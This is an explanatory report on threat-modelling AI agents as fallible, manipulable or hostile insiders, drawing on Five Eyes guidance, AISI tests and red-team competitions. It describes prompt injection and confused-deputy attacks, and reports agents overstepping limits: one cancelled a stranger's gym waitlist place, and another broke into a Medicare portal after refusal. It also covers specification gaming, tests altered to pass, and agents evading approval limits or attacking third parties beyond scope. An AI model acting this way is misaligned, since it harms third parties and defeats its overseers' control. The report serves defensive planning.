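# Threat modelling for AI systems treated as fallible, manipulable or hostile insiders

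## What it means to treat an AI system as an insider

Threat modelling means writing down what an organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what defences exist. Security engineers have long done this for software and, less rigorously, for staff. Now that organisations give AI systems credentials, data and the power to act, some engineers plan for those systems much as they plan for people with inside access, who may make mistakes, be deceived or act against instructions.

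*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates the reasoning with a small scenario. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance, dated May 2026, with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. In the scenario, a company gives an AI agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches on the company's devices. A malicious user inside the company asks the agent to apply the security patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing in the set-up accounts for the request coming from someone outside the privileged IT group.

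The agencies offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happened, but its steps are ordinary, and none involves stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the code. A firewall log records which connections the firewall allowed and which it blocked, so a culprit would want to delete it before an investigator could use it. The user presumably lacks permission to delete the log, but the agent can delete it, although it does not need that ability to install patches. The harm requires both insiders, because the user wants the log deleted and the agent has the access to do it. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to logs.

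### What an AI agent consists of

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses the working definition of a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. For security purposes, it is more useful to define an agent slightly more fully, as a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task and can act without a person directing each step.

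An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness connects the model to tools (programs that send email, query a database or run commands), to data sources such as web pages and company documents, and to a memory that keeps notes from one session to the next. The agent also holds credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that prove it is authorised to use other systems.

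A run typically starts with a user's message or a trigger, such as the release of a new patch. The harness gathers the standing instructions, the request, the contents of memory and any documents it has fetched, and passes them to the model as text. When the model returns text formatted as a tool call, such as a call to run an installer on particular machines, the harness runs the tool under the agent's credentials. It then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Some agents can also create sub-agents and pass them parts of the job.

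A chatbot may contain the same model as an agent, but a person decides what to do with its output. If a chatbot recommends deleting the firewall logs, nothing happens until somebody with permission follows the advice. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) makes the same distinction between language models on their own, which passively answer questions, and agents, which take actions, mostly in the virtual world so far.

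An attacker can exploit each part that makes an agent useful. Data sources bring in text written by strangers. Tools return text to the model as well as acting on its output, so a compromised tool can give the model instructions. A false premise stored in the agent's memory can affect decisions long after its source is gone. Someone who steals the agent's access token can impersonate the agent.

### What a threat model contains

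A threat model for an agent needs five entries. For the update agent they might read like this:

| Entry | What it records | The update agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the organisation wants to protect | The devices, the files on them, the firewall logs |
| Actors | Who or what could cause harm | A user outside the IT group; an outsider who plants text where the agent will read it; the agent itself |
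| Routes | How an actor could reach an asset | A plain request; instructions hidden in a patch's release notes; a stolen token |
| Controls | What stands in the way | No write access to logs; human approval for deletions; a check on who is asking |
| Remaining risk | The harm still possible with the controls in place | A faulty or malicious patch that the agent installs on every device, because installing patches is its job |

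A threat model for conventional software would normally list the update program among the assets or the routes. Treating an AI system as an insider mostly means listing it among the actors instead. The engineer must then ask what the agent could do with its access if its output were wrong for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of. Adjusting permissions cannot remove the risk in the last row, because an agent that can install good patches can also install bad ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend doing this exercise while planning a deployment, because an agent can change the threats to an existing system. They also advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is in effect a judgement about how much risk remains after controls are applied.

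### Who counts as an insider

Specialists in personnel security, the field that deals with harm from trusted staff, disagree about how to define "insider", and the disagreement matters more for software than for people. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person who "betrays trust" through conduct that could cause harm. An organisation extends trust by giving someone access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation, and the insider exploits that access or intends to. For AI, they propose changing only "person" to "entity".

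The UK's National Protective Security Authority once used a similar definition, under which an insider was someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In May 2023 it adopted a much broader definition, which covers any person with current or past "authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources". The definition no longer includes conduct, which three companion terms now cover. Insider risk is the likelihood and impact of harm from what an insider does or fails to do. An insider threat is an insider, or group of insiders, that intends to cause harm or is likely to. An insider event is the activity itself, deliberate or not.

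NPSA gave several reasons for the change. Its research had found that people also caused harm without intending to, a literature review had shown that most definitions were based on access, and the old term did not distinguish the whole workforce from the few dangerous people in it. Martin, who headed NPSA under its former name, and Mercer object that the new wording makes everyone an insider. NPSA would probably agree, since it says that an organisation with people has risk.

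If "entity" replaces "person" in both definitions, the update agent is not an insider under Martin and Mercer's definition when the company installs it. It becomes one when it deletes the logs, though a reader may still wonder whether a program that did what a user asked has betrayed anyone. Martin and Mercer answer that intentionality ranges from deliberate to unwitting, so an agent manipulated by someone else can still qualify as an insider. They doubt that current language models intend anything in the human sense.

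Under NPSA's wording, the agent is an insider from the moment it receives its credentials, and the deletion is an insider event regardless of the agent's intent. The phrase "likely to" in the definition of an insider threat covers an agent that is easy to manipulate, without attributing any purpose to it. The broader wording also covers cases that are easy to overlook. A chatbot with no tools counts if its documents include the personnel files, because it then has knowledge of the organisation's resources. A retired agent counts because it once had access, and its keys may still work. Martin and Mercer think it less plausible that an AI system could keep doing harm after its removal, as a resentful former employee might. That seems right about the model itself, but less so about its credentials, which someone could still use if nobody revoked them.

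Most official definitions, however, do not cover software. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also refers to "any person" with authorised access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the US frameworks it reviewed refer to a person or to personnel. It also found that the frameworks share two elements that fit an AI model well enough: authorised access, and damaging acts that may be intentional or unintentional. The gap remains in CISA's first revision of its insider guide since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the revision covers AI used to deceive employees but not AI agents as insiders, an omission that several security executives criticised. The Five Eyes guidance comes closer, warning that an attacker can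 exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat.

The access-based view defines an insider as a person or system that could cause harm through access the organisation has legitimately granted. It is the more practical of the two views for planning, because an organisation has to set permissions before it has seen any behaviour. The drawback, as Martin and Mercer point out, is that the term no longer picks out particular people or systems, so the organisation must decide separately how capable and how hostile an actor to plan for.

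The comparison with employees also holds only in part. Martin and Mercer compared the usual measures for people with possible measures for AI and found that most of those used after hiring carried over, including access controls, automated monitoring, reporting channels and the investigation of leads. Vetting carried over badly because an AI model has no work history to verify and, for now, no criminal record. The nearest substitutes are tests before deployment and the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. The only disciplinary sanction left is decommissioning, and it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense.

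### How an agent comes to do harm, and what limits it

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system and indirect when it is in material the system reads. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions for an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a CV with hidden instructions for a screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

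The weakness comes from the way language models work. A model receives a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates the operator's instructions from a stranger's text. Developers train models to give priority to instructions over data, or mark for the model which passages are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks it. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC thinks prompt injection may never have a reliable fix, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Its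 advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The NCSC prefers to regard a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program with high privileges that someone induces to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. The update agent is one, and it was confused without any hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another, a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every entry comes from a trusted identity. The Record notes that the traditional fixes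 for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That is true of the model's own judgement about whose instructions to follow, but software outside the model can still check, before each tool call, whether the person behind the request has the right to make it.

Least privilege means giving an actor only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. A calendar bot, for instance, should be able to read only the meetings of the user who asked. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees, such as where a stranger's email enters the model's input. Agents have many trust boundaries, since the result of almost every tool call crosses one.

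A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds regardless of what the model produces. An example is a network rule that lets the update agent reach only the patch server. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that scans incoming email for injected instructions, works only some of the time. The Frontier Model Forum sees a place for both, because deterministic limits on their own may make an agent less useful than its owner wants, but it warns against relying on detection alone. Deterministic controls also largely determine the blast radius, which is the extent of the harm possible if one component fails or an attacker takes it over. The same injection may do little harm through an agent with narrow permissions but cause a serious data leak through one that can reach the whole file system and its stored credentials.

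A deterministic control can still be unsafe, though. The permission check in the firewall-log scenario was deterministic and worked correctly, but the company had configured it to allow the deletion.

The steps depend on one another, which sets their order. An organisation first decides what kind of actor to assume and checks that assumption against real incidents and experiments, because a control that suffices against honest mistakes may fail against manipulation. It then maps the system and lists what could go wrong. It uses that list to restrict the agent's identity and access, limit the damage a manipulated agent could do with the access it keeps, and choose which actions a person must approve. Monitoring is meant to catch what those limits let through. Staff need training because they instruct the agents and act on the results. The organisation also has to test all of these defences,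 and its response to an incident, before it depends on them.

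## Deciding what kind of actor to assume

A threat model has to state how each actor might cause harm, because that determines which controls are worth using. An engineer can assume that an AI agent makes mistakes, that somebody manipulates it, or that it works against its instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice from May 2026, in which the NCSC asks organisations to consider what could happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or came under someone else's influence.

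These are planning assumptions. An engineer can assume that a model is hostile without believing that it wants anything, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without accusing its staff of theft.

### Three assumptions and what they cost

The mildest assumption is that the agent will make mistakes. It may misread a request, act on false information its model generated, or complete a task in a way its owner never intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. The controls for error make mistakes smaller and easier to reverse. They include precise instructions, narrow permissions, backups, and a default of stopping to ask a person when the situation is unclear. Most organisations already have some of these, so the main extra work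 is checking what the agent does and answering its questions. Backups matter more for agents than for staff because an agent can finish doing damage before anyone notices. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped a start-up's production database in nine seconds.

Manipulation covers both prompt injection and the plain request in the firewall-log scenario, so the "outsider" may be anyone who is not entitled to instruct the agent. Testing with honest inputs reveals little about this risk, because the attacker chooses the input. The organisation has to treat every email, web page and tool result as possibly hostile, check the requester's rights at the moment of each action, and restrict where the agent can send data. The agencies warn in particular about software that checks permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit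 the old "allow" decision later. These controls also limit what the agent can do; for example, an email agent that can write only to existing contacts cannot answer a new customer.

If the agent may work against its instructions, the engineer cannot rely on its cooperation anywhere, including to obey an instruction to leave the logs alone or to report accurately what it did. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down in an emergency and trace each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

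The experience of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, gives some idea of how disruptive this assumption can be. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August. It resumed most evaluation work only around the start of October. By then several teams, with support from the NCSC, had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how they design evaluations. AISI deliberately looks for dangerous behaviour, so the disruption it faced is probably near the upper end. Even so, few companies would accept a similar interruption for an agent that sorts invoices.

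One deployment may need all three assumptions. Suppose an agent pays suppliers. It might pay an invoice twice by mistake. A fraudster might send it an invoice with hidden text that changes the supplier's bank details. The agent might also split a large payment into parts that fall below the limit for human approval, against its instructions, to meet a target for paying on time. A manager who approves large payments might catch the duplicate and the new bank details, but would never see the split payment. If the payment system itself caps the daily total for each supplier, the loss is limited in all three cases. Planning for all three therefore takes less than three separate sets of controls, because a cap that does not depend on the model's behaviour works under each assumption. The company can also apply the strictest assumption only to payments, and plan only for ordinary mistakes in the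 reminder letters the same agent writes.

### Martin and Mercer's nine variables

Martin and Mercer describe insiders in finer detail. They start from six variables on which known human cases differ (intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence) and add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. They acknowledge that the variables overlap; for instance, concealment implies some deception, and deception implies some intent.

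The comparison with people holds only loosely for intentionality. A person's act normally reflects that person's own intent, but the intent behind an AI system's act may belong to a contractor who built in a backdoor or a disgruntled employee who uses the system to invent customer complaints. It is also possible that nobody intended harm, as when staff publish inaccurate marketing copy without checking it. Martin and Mercer also allow that deceptive behaviour could emerge without anyone designing or requesting it. An investigator may therefore learn more by asking whose purpose an action served than what the agent meant.

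External influence carries over well from human insiders to AI systems. The human insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence service, and an attacker can direct an AI system too. Vulnerability to manipulation also carries over, but the mechanisms differ. Fraudsters exploit people's emotions and financial troubles, while a language model responds to wording, sometimes including flattery and "please". Martin and Mercer cite research suggesting that models trained to follow instructions, as deployers want, tend to be easier to manipulate. However, an engineer can test a huge number of manipulations on a model, perhaps within a day, which no employer could do with a job applicant.

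Covertness fits less neatly. A spy hides to avoid capture, but people may miss an agent's actions because they are so numerous and fast. Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data probably includes every publicly known insider case. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

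Most known human insiders turn to harmful activity after they join. An AI system may arrive with a hidden fault, or it may change after deployment. Martin and Mercer use the term "prompt-rot" for the gradual alteration of a system's instructions by well-meaning developers. An upgraded system is in effect a new insider with its predecessor's access, and they warn that organisations may examine it less closely than the original.

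The comparison with human insiders holds best for access. Employees collect permissions as they move between roles, and agents can do the same. An AI system often starts with access to far more data than any employee, because that is the reason for deploying it. It might also obtain more by telling an administrator that it cannot do its job otherwise. The comparison also holds for competence, since a more skilful insider can do more harm, but a single upgrade can suddenly make an agent much more competent. In early 2025 Martin and Mercer thought it uncertain whether AI systems could discover anything genuinely new. AISI's tests in late 2026 suggest that some now can, at least in network security.

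The comparison is weakest on physicality and accountability. Most AI systems can affect physical objects only through other equipment, so a threat model should list any industrial or building controls the agent can reach. The NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access the agent receives, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

### Where the comparison fails

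An employer can deter people because they have something to lose and can foresee losing it. An AI agent has no salary, reputation or liberty at stake, and decommissioning one agent does not discourage the next. For AI insiders, Martin and Mercer propose that an organisation deter outside attackers by trying to convince them that any attempt to manipulate its agents will fail and become public.

Developers can penalise unwanted behaviour in training, but the results are uneven. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that such penalties sometimes teach a model subtler ways to cheat. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main training methods for language models, argues more broadly that no available fix is dependable yet. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually cannot retrain it. It can, however, take access away,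 and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Motive is also a poor guide. Those who vet staff look for debts, suspicious associations and psychological weaknesses, none of which has a direct equivalent in software. A post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, argues more broadly that AI systems need no motive to cause catastrophic harm. QA, a training company with a commercial interest in the subject, sponsored the post, but the argument is sound. The post adds that security programmes expect people to keep fairly predictable hours, work within known roles and explain themselves when asked, while agents run continuously and multiply quickly.

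This loss may be smaller than it seems, because Martin and Mercer concede that specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs even in people. The ISACA post lists other things to look for, such as excessive permissions, unclear boundaries and exposure to manipulated inputs. An engineer can check for all of these before the agent acts.

The human comparison also obscures the fact that many copies of an agent can fail in the same way. If a fraudulent email deceives one clerk, a colleague may still recognise it. A text that manipulates one copy of an agent will probably work on others with the same model and instructions, although it may not work every time because the model's output is partly random. Having 500 copies is therefore more like having one insider with 500 sets of credentials than having 500 independent employees. But the organisation can also fix every copy with one correction.

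A common safeguard is to have a second actor check the first. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate consequence and that redundant agents check one another's outputs. But if all of them run the same model, they may agree only because they share the same weakness. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors as checks, which should help, though models trained on similar text could still share some faults.

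### The case for ordinary cyber security

Some security professionals think all this overstates how novel agents are. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The ISACA post describes agents as a new class of insider, but it also provides evidence for this view. It lists inherited access as one of the biggest risks, because agents in many workplaces operate with the same permissions as the employees who use them. On this account, if a company's sales agent can read payroll files, its sales staff could already read them.

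The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also place AI security within established cyber security frameworks. They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats. An organisation can therefore apply the practices it already uses for identity, access, monitoring and incident response. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about AI-powered attacks from outside. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the necessary tools and standards already exist and that only the urgency is new.

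This argument is persuasive about who should do the work and what most of the controls should be. A separate AI security team with its own list of permissions could easily miss what the existing team knows about the network. But the argument does not settle what to assume about the agent. The payment agent and the update agent both do harm through access they need, but a capable model may also obtain access that nobody gave it. Security teams have long planned for actors that do this, though they usually assume those actors are outside the organisation. The agencies themselves note that governance designed for people does not always suit autonomous agents, and that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature. An organisation can follow their advice on frameworks and still list the agent as an actor in its threat model.

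### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Two are American, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the other four countries contributed one each. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically about agents, with more than 100 recommendations over 30 pages.

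Their main advice is that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and should value resilience, reversibility and containment above efficiency. It also limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and warns against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, last modified in September), keeps the restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

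A careful engineer would accept most of the first part, since it requires no view on why an agent might misbehave. The restriction on tasks is more demanding, but it still leaves many organisations plenty to do, and the NCSC expects significant benefits where work is repetitive, well understood and low in risk. Small firms may lose almost nothing for now. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports that 43% of small and medium-sized Australian firms in a survey used AI to some degree, but that more complex uses, including agents, remained largely unused.

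Larger deployers would give up more by following this advice, because an agent is often most valuable where it has sensitive access. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the update agent in the guidance's own scenario, since installing software on every company device is not a low-risk task. But slow patching is also dangerous, and Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems within hours. A company that cannot patch that fast by hand might be safer with a tightly restricted agent than with no agent. Conventional patching software, which needs no language model, might be safer still. The agencies ask for this comparison when they tell organisations to consider the full range of solutions before choosing an agent.

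The guidance to restrict agents to low-risk tasks includes no estimate of the benefits that deployers would forgo, and parts of it assume that some will go further. For example, it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, a precaution that would be unnecessary if every agent did only low-risk work. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, starts instead with how much autonomy a system needs. According to DIGIT, that advice recognises that some agents work in live production systems with little or no human intervention. The restriction to low-risk tasks therefore makes most sense as a default. A deployer who departs from it should be able to say what the agent achieves that a safer tool could not, and which controls make up for the added risk.

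### When "weak" stops being a safe assumption

A weak insider makes mistakes and can be manipulated, but does not plan skilfully against the organisation. That description combines claims about ability and inclination, which an engineer should check separately. If an outsider manipulates the agent, the outsider supplies the inclination, and only the agent's ability limits the damage.

The evidence on ability changed quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route.

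Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models received network access but no login credentials for a company's systems. They were told only to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research division. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

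The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security team was watching. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services that most companies use. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before.

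A configuration error in the test let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The error makes the result weaker evidence about attacks from outside, but more relevant to insiders, because a deployed agent also starts inside the network. The agent usually has credentials that the models in the test did not have.

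OpenAI rates both Astra models "critical" for cyber security under its own risk framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The public versions have safeguards against cyber misuse, but those safeguards may not protect anyone for long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model could match it between about March and June 2027. Haigh also expects the capability to reach open-weight models during 2027.

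The evidence on whether newer models are more inclined to misbehave is mixed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced about half as many serious warnings in simulated internal coding work. Yet when AISI tested whether models would stay within an authorised task, Astra completed a simulated attack on third parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. A new model may therefore go wrong less often in everyday work but still be capable of much greater harm when it does.

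An organisation can no longer safely assume a model is weak once the model could use the agent's tools and access to get past the organisation's actual defences. For many organisations, The Last Ones is a better benchmark than Zero Energy, because Haigh thinks the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones. A model that can complete The Last Ones should not be treated as weak if its agent can run code on a poorly defended network, though it is still weak in practice if its only tool reads one person's calendar. The assumption can also become unsafe without any change to the agent's permissions. The NCSC now advises organisations to regard any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A threat model should therefore name the model version it covers and be reviewed whenever that model is upgraded.

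### A decision table

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the harm an agent could do grows with its access and the stakes of its task. The table therefore starts with access, followed by how much text from outsiders the agent reads and how capable its model is. A "strong" model is one that can complete an attack like The Last Ones without human help. The cut-offs are judgements, and an agent that fits more than one row should get the strictest treatment among them.

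| Access | Exposure to outsiders | Model | Assume | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text from non-sensitive material | Low | Any | Error | A person checks the draft |
| Reads sensitive data but cannot send it out or run code | Low | Any | Error, and manipulation by its own users | Check each user's right to see the data |
| Reads sensitive data and sends messages | High | Any | Error and manipulation | Restrict recipients, or give reading and sending to separate agents |
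| Makes payments or other changes that are hard to undo | Any | Any | All three, for those actions | Fixed limits in the receiving system; human approval above them |
| Runs code on the company network | Any | Not strong | Error and manipulation | Narrow permissions, backups and isolation from valuable systems |
| Runs code on the company network | Low | Strong | All three | Add logs the agent cannot alter, independent monitoring and a tested shutdown |
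| Runs code on the company network | High | Strong | All three | Apply every control above, or do not deploy |

Exposure can be indirect. An agent that never opens outside email still has high exposure if another agent sends it summaries of that email, because the summaries may carry an attacker's instructions. If a model's capability is unknown, the engineer should treat the model as strong, at least until someone has tested it.

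## Checking the assumption against incidents and experiments

By late 2026 engineers had enough incidents and experiments to check these assumptions against. An incident in ordinary use proves that a failure can happen with the safeguards customers have, but nobody knows how many runs went without one. Testers count every attempt, so a test can give a failure rate. But that rate holds only under the test's conditions, and testers often reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Some of the most serious events of 2026 fall between these two categories, because agents in tests or internal research broke into other people's systems.

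### Error and overreach

A small but clear example comes from ordinary use at an Australian gym. On 10 August 2026 ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular class. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the agent changed the gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's reply that it had tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list and "it actually went through", so Andrew was now third. He asked the agent to restore that person's place, but it could not. He then warned the gym about the flaw, according to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks.

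The booking software made this easy. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software checked whether a customer could make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether they owned the reservation they were cancelling. A person with some technical skill could have used the same gap. Most customers would never have looked for it, and those who found it would have known they were cancelling someone else's place.

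Nobody manipulated the agent, and it disclosed the cancellation in its own message. ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It is a stretch to call this a mistake in the everyday sense. Andrew asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing part of it, which harmed a stranger and could not be undone. A threat model would have missed this if it covered only misread requests and false information, or if it listed only Andrew's own bookings as assets.

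Developers see similar shortcuts in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team et al., 2026) explains that a model learning to write software may pass an automated check by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. The team used another model to look for such solutions, withheld the reward when it found one, and had to update its criteria during training as new tricks appeared. An agent that has learned to satisfy a check by any means that works may carry the habit into a job, although this does not prove that the gym's agent did so.

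The other Australian case involved a government system and an agent that OpenAI was using internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, the agent, which was researching medical spending, tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

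Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That description is fair, and the behaviour does not require hostility. The agent had a legitimate research task and kept going after the permitted routes ran out. Engineers who plan for overreach should therefore expect a capable model to go as far as breaking into somebody else's computer.

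The case is weaker evidence about the products that companies buy, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which suggests that it happened in one of those runs, although Asianet Newsable thought it unclear whether the agent was being tested. Dividing the known incidents by those billions of runs would not show that the risk is negligible, because OpenAI could count only the intrusions it recognised, and many of the runs may have offered no opportunity to do harm.

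Almost as striking is how slowly anyone found out.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned of the intrusion | Days since it happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Up to 54 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | ASD | 88 |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the responsible minister | 90 |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers, the AI Safety Institute and the National Office of Cyber Security | 92 |

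OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for public tip-offs, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message. The agency appears to have learned of the intrusion from that email rather than from its own monitoring. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. Its head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both agreed.

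These delays matter for choosing an assumption as well as for incident response. For nearly two months, neither OpenAI nor an organisation tracking publicly known intrusions by agents would have counted this one. A short list of incidents is weak evidence that agents rarely overreach, at least while their owners mostly look for such events in hindsight and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

### Manipulation

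The best evidence on manipulation comes from public competitions in which organisers pay outsiders to attack agents and count the results. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), written by researchers at Gray Swan and AISI, describes 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, and gave the attacker a harmful result to bring about. In one example, a user persuaded an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 advanced models for a share of $171,800. The organisers hid the models' identities, used automated judges and let human experts decide appeals.

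The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or roughly once in 29. They repeatedly got every model to produce every type of harmful behaviour in the test. Attackers succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Direct attacks worked in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as misuse of a tool, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. An organisation that lets only trusted staff type instructions to its agent is therefore blocking the type of attack that succeeded less often.

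*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second competition, which covered only indirect attacks and set a harder target. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, then gave the user a final answer with no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary of urgent messages. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

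The success rates for indirect attacks in the two competitions, 27.1% and then single figures within a year, are not directly comparable. The second competition counted attempts instead of sessions, excluded most attacks that a user might have noticed, and tested newer models. Some of the difference may be real progress, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

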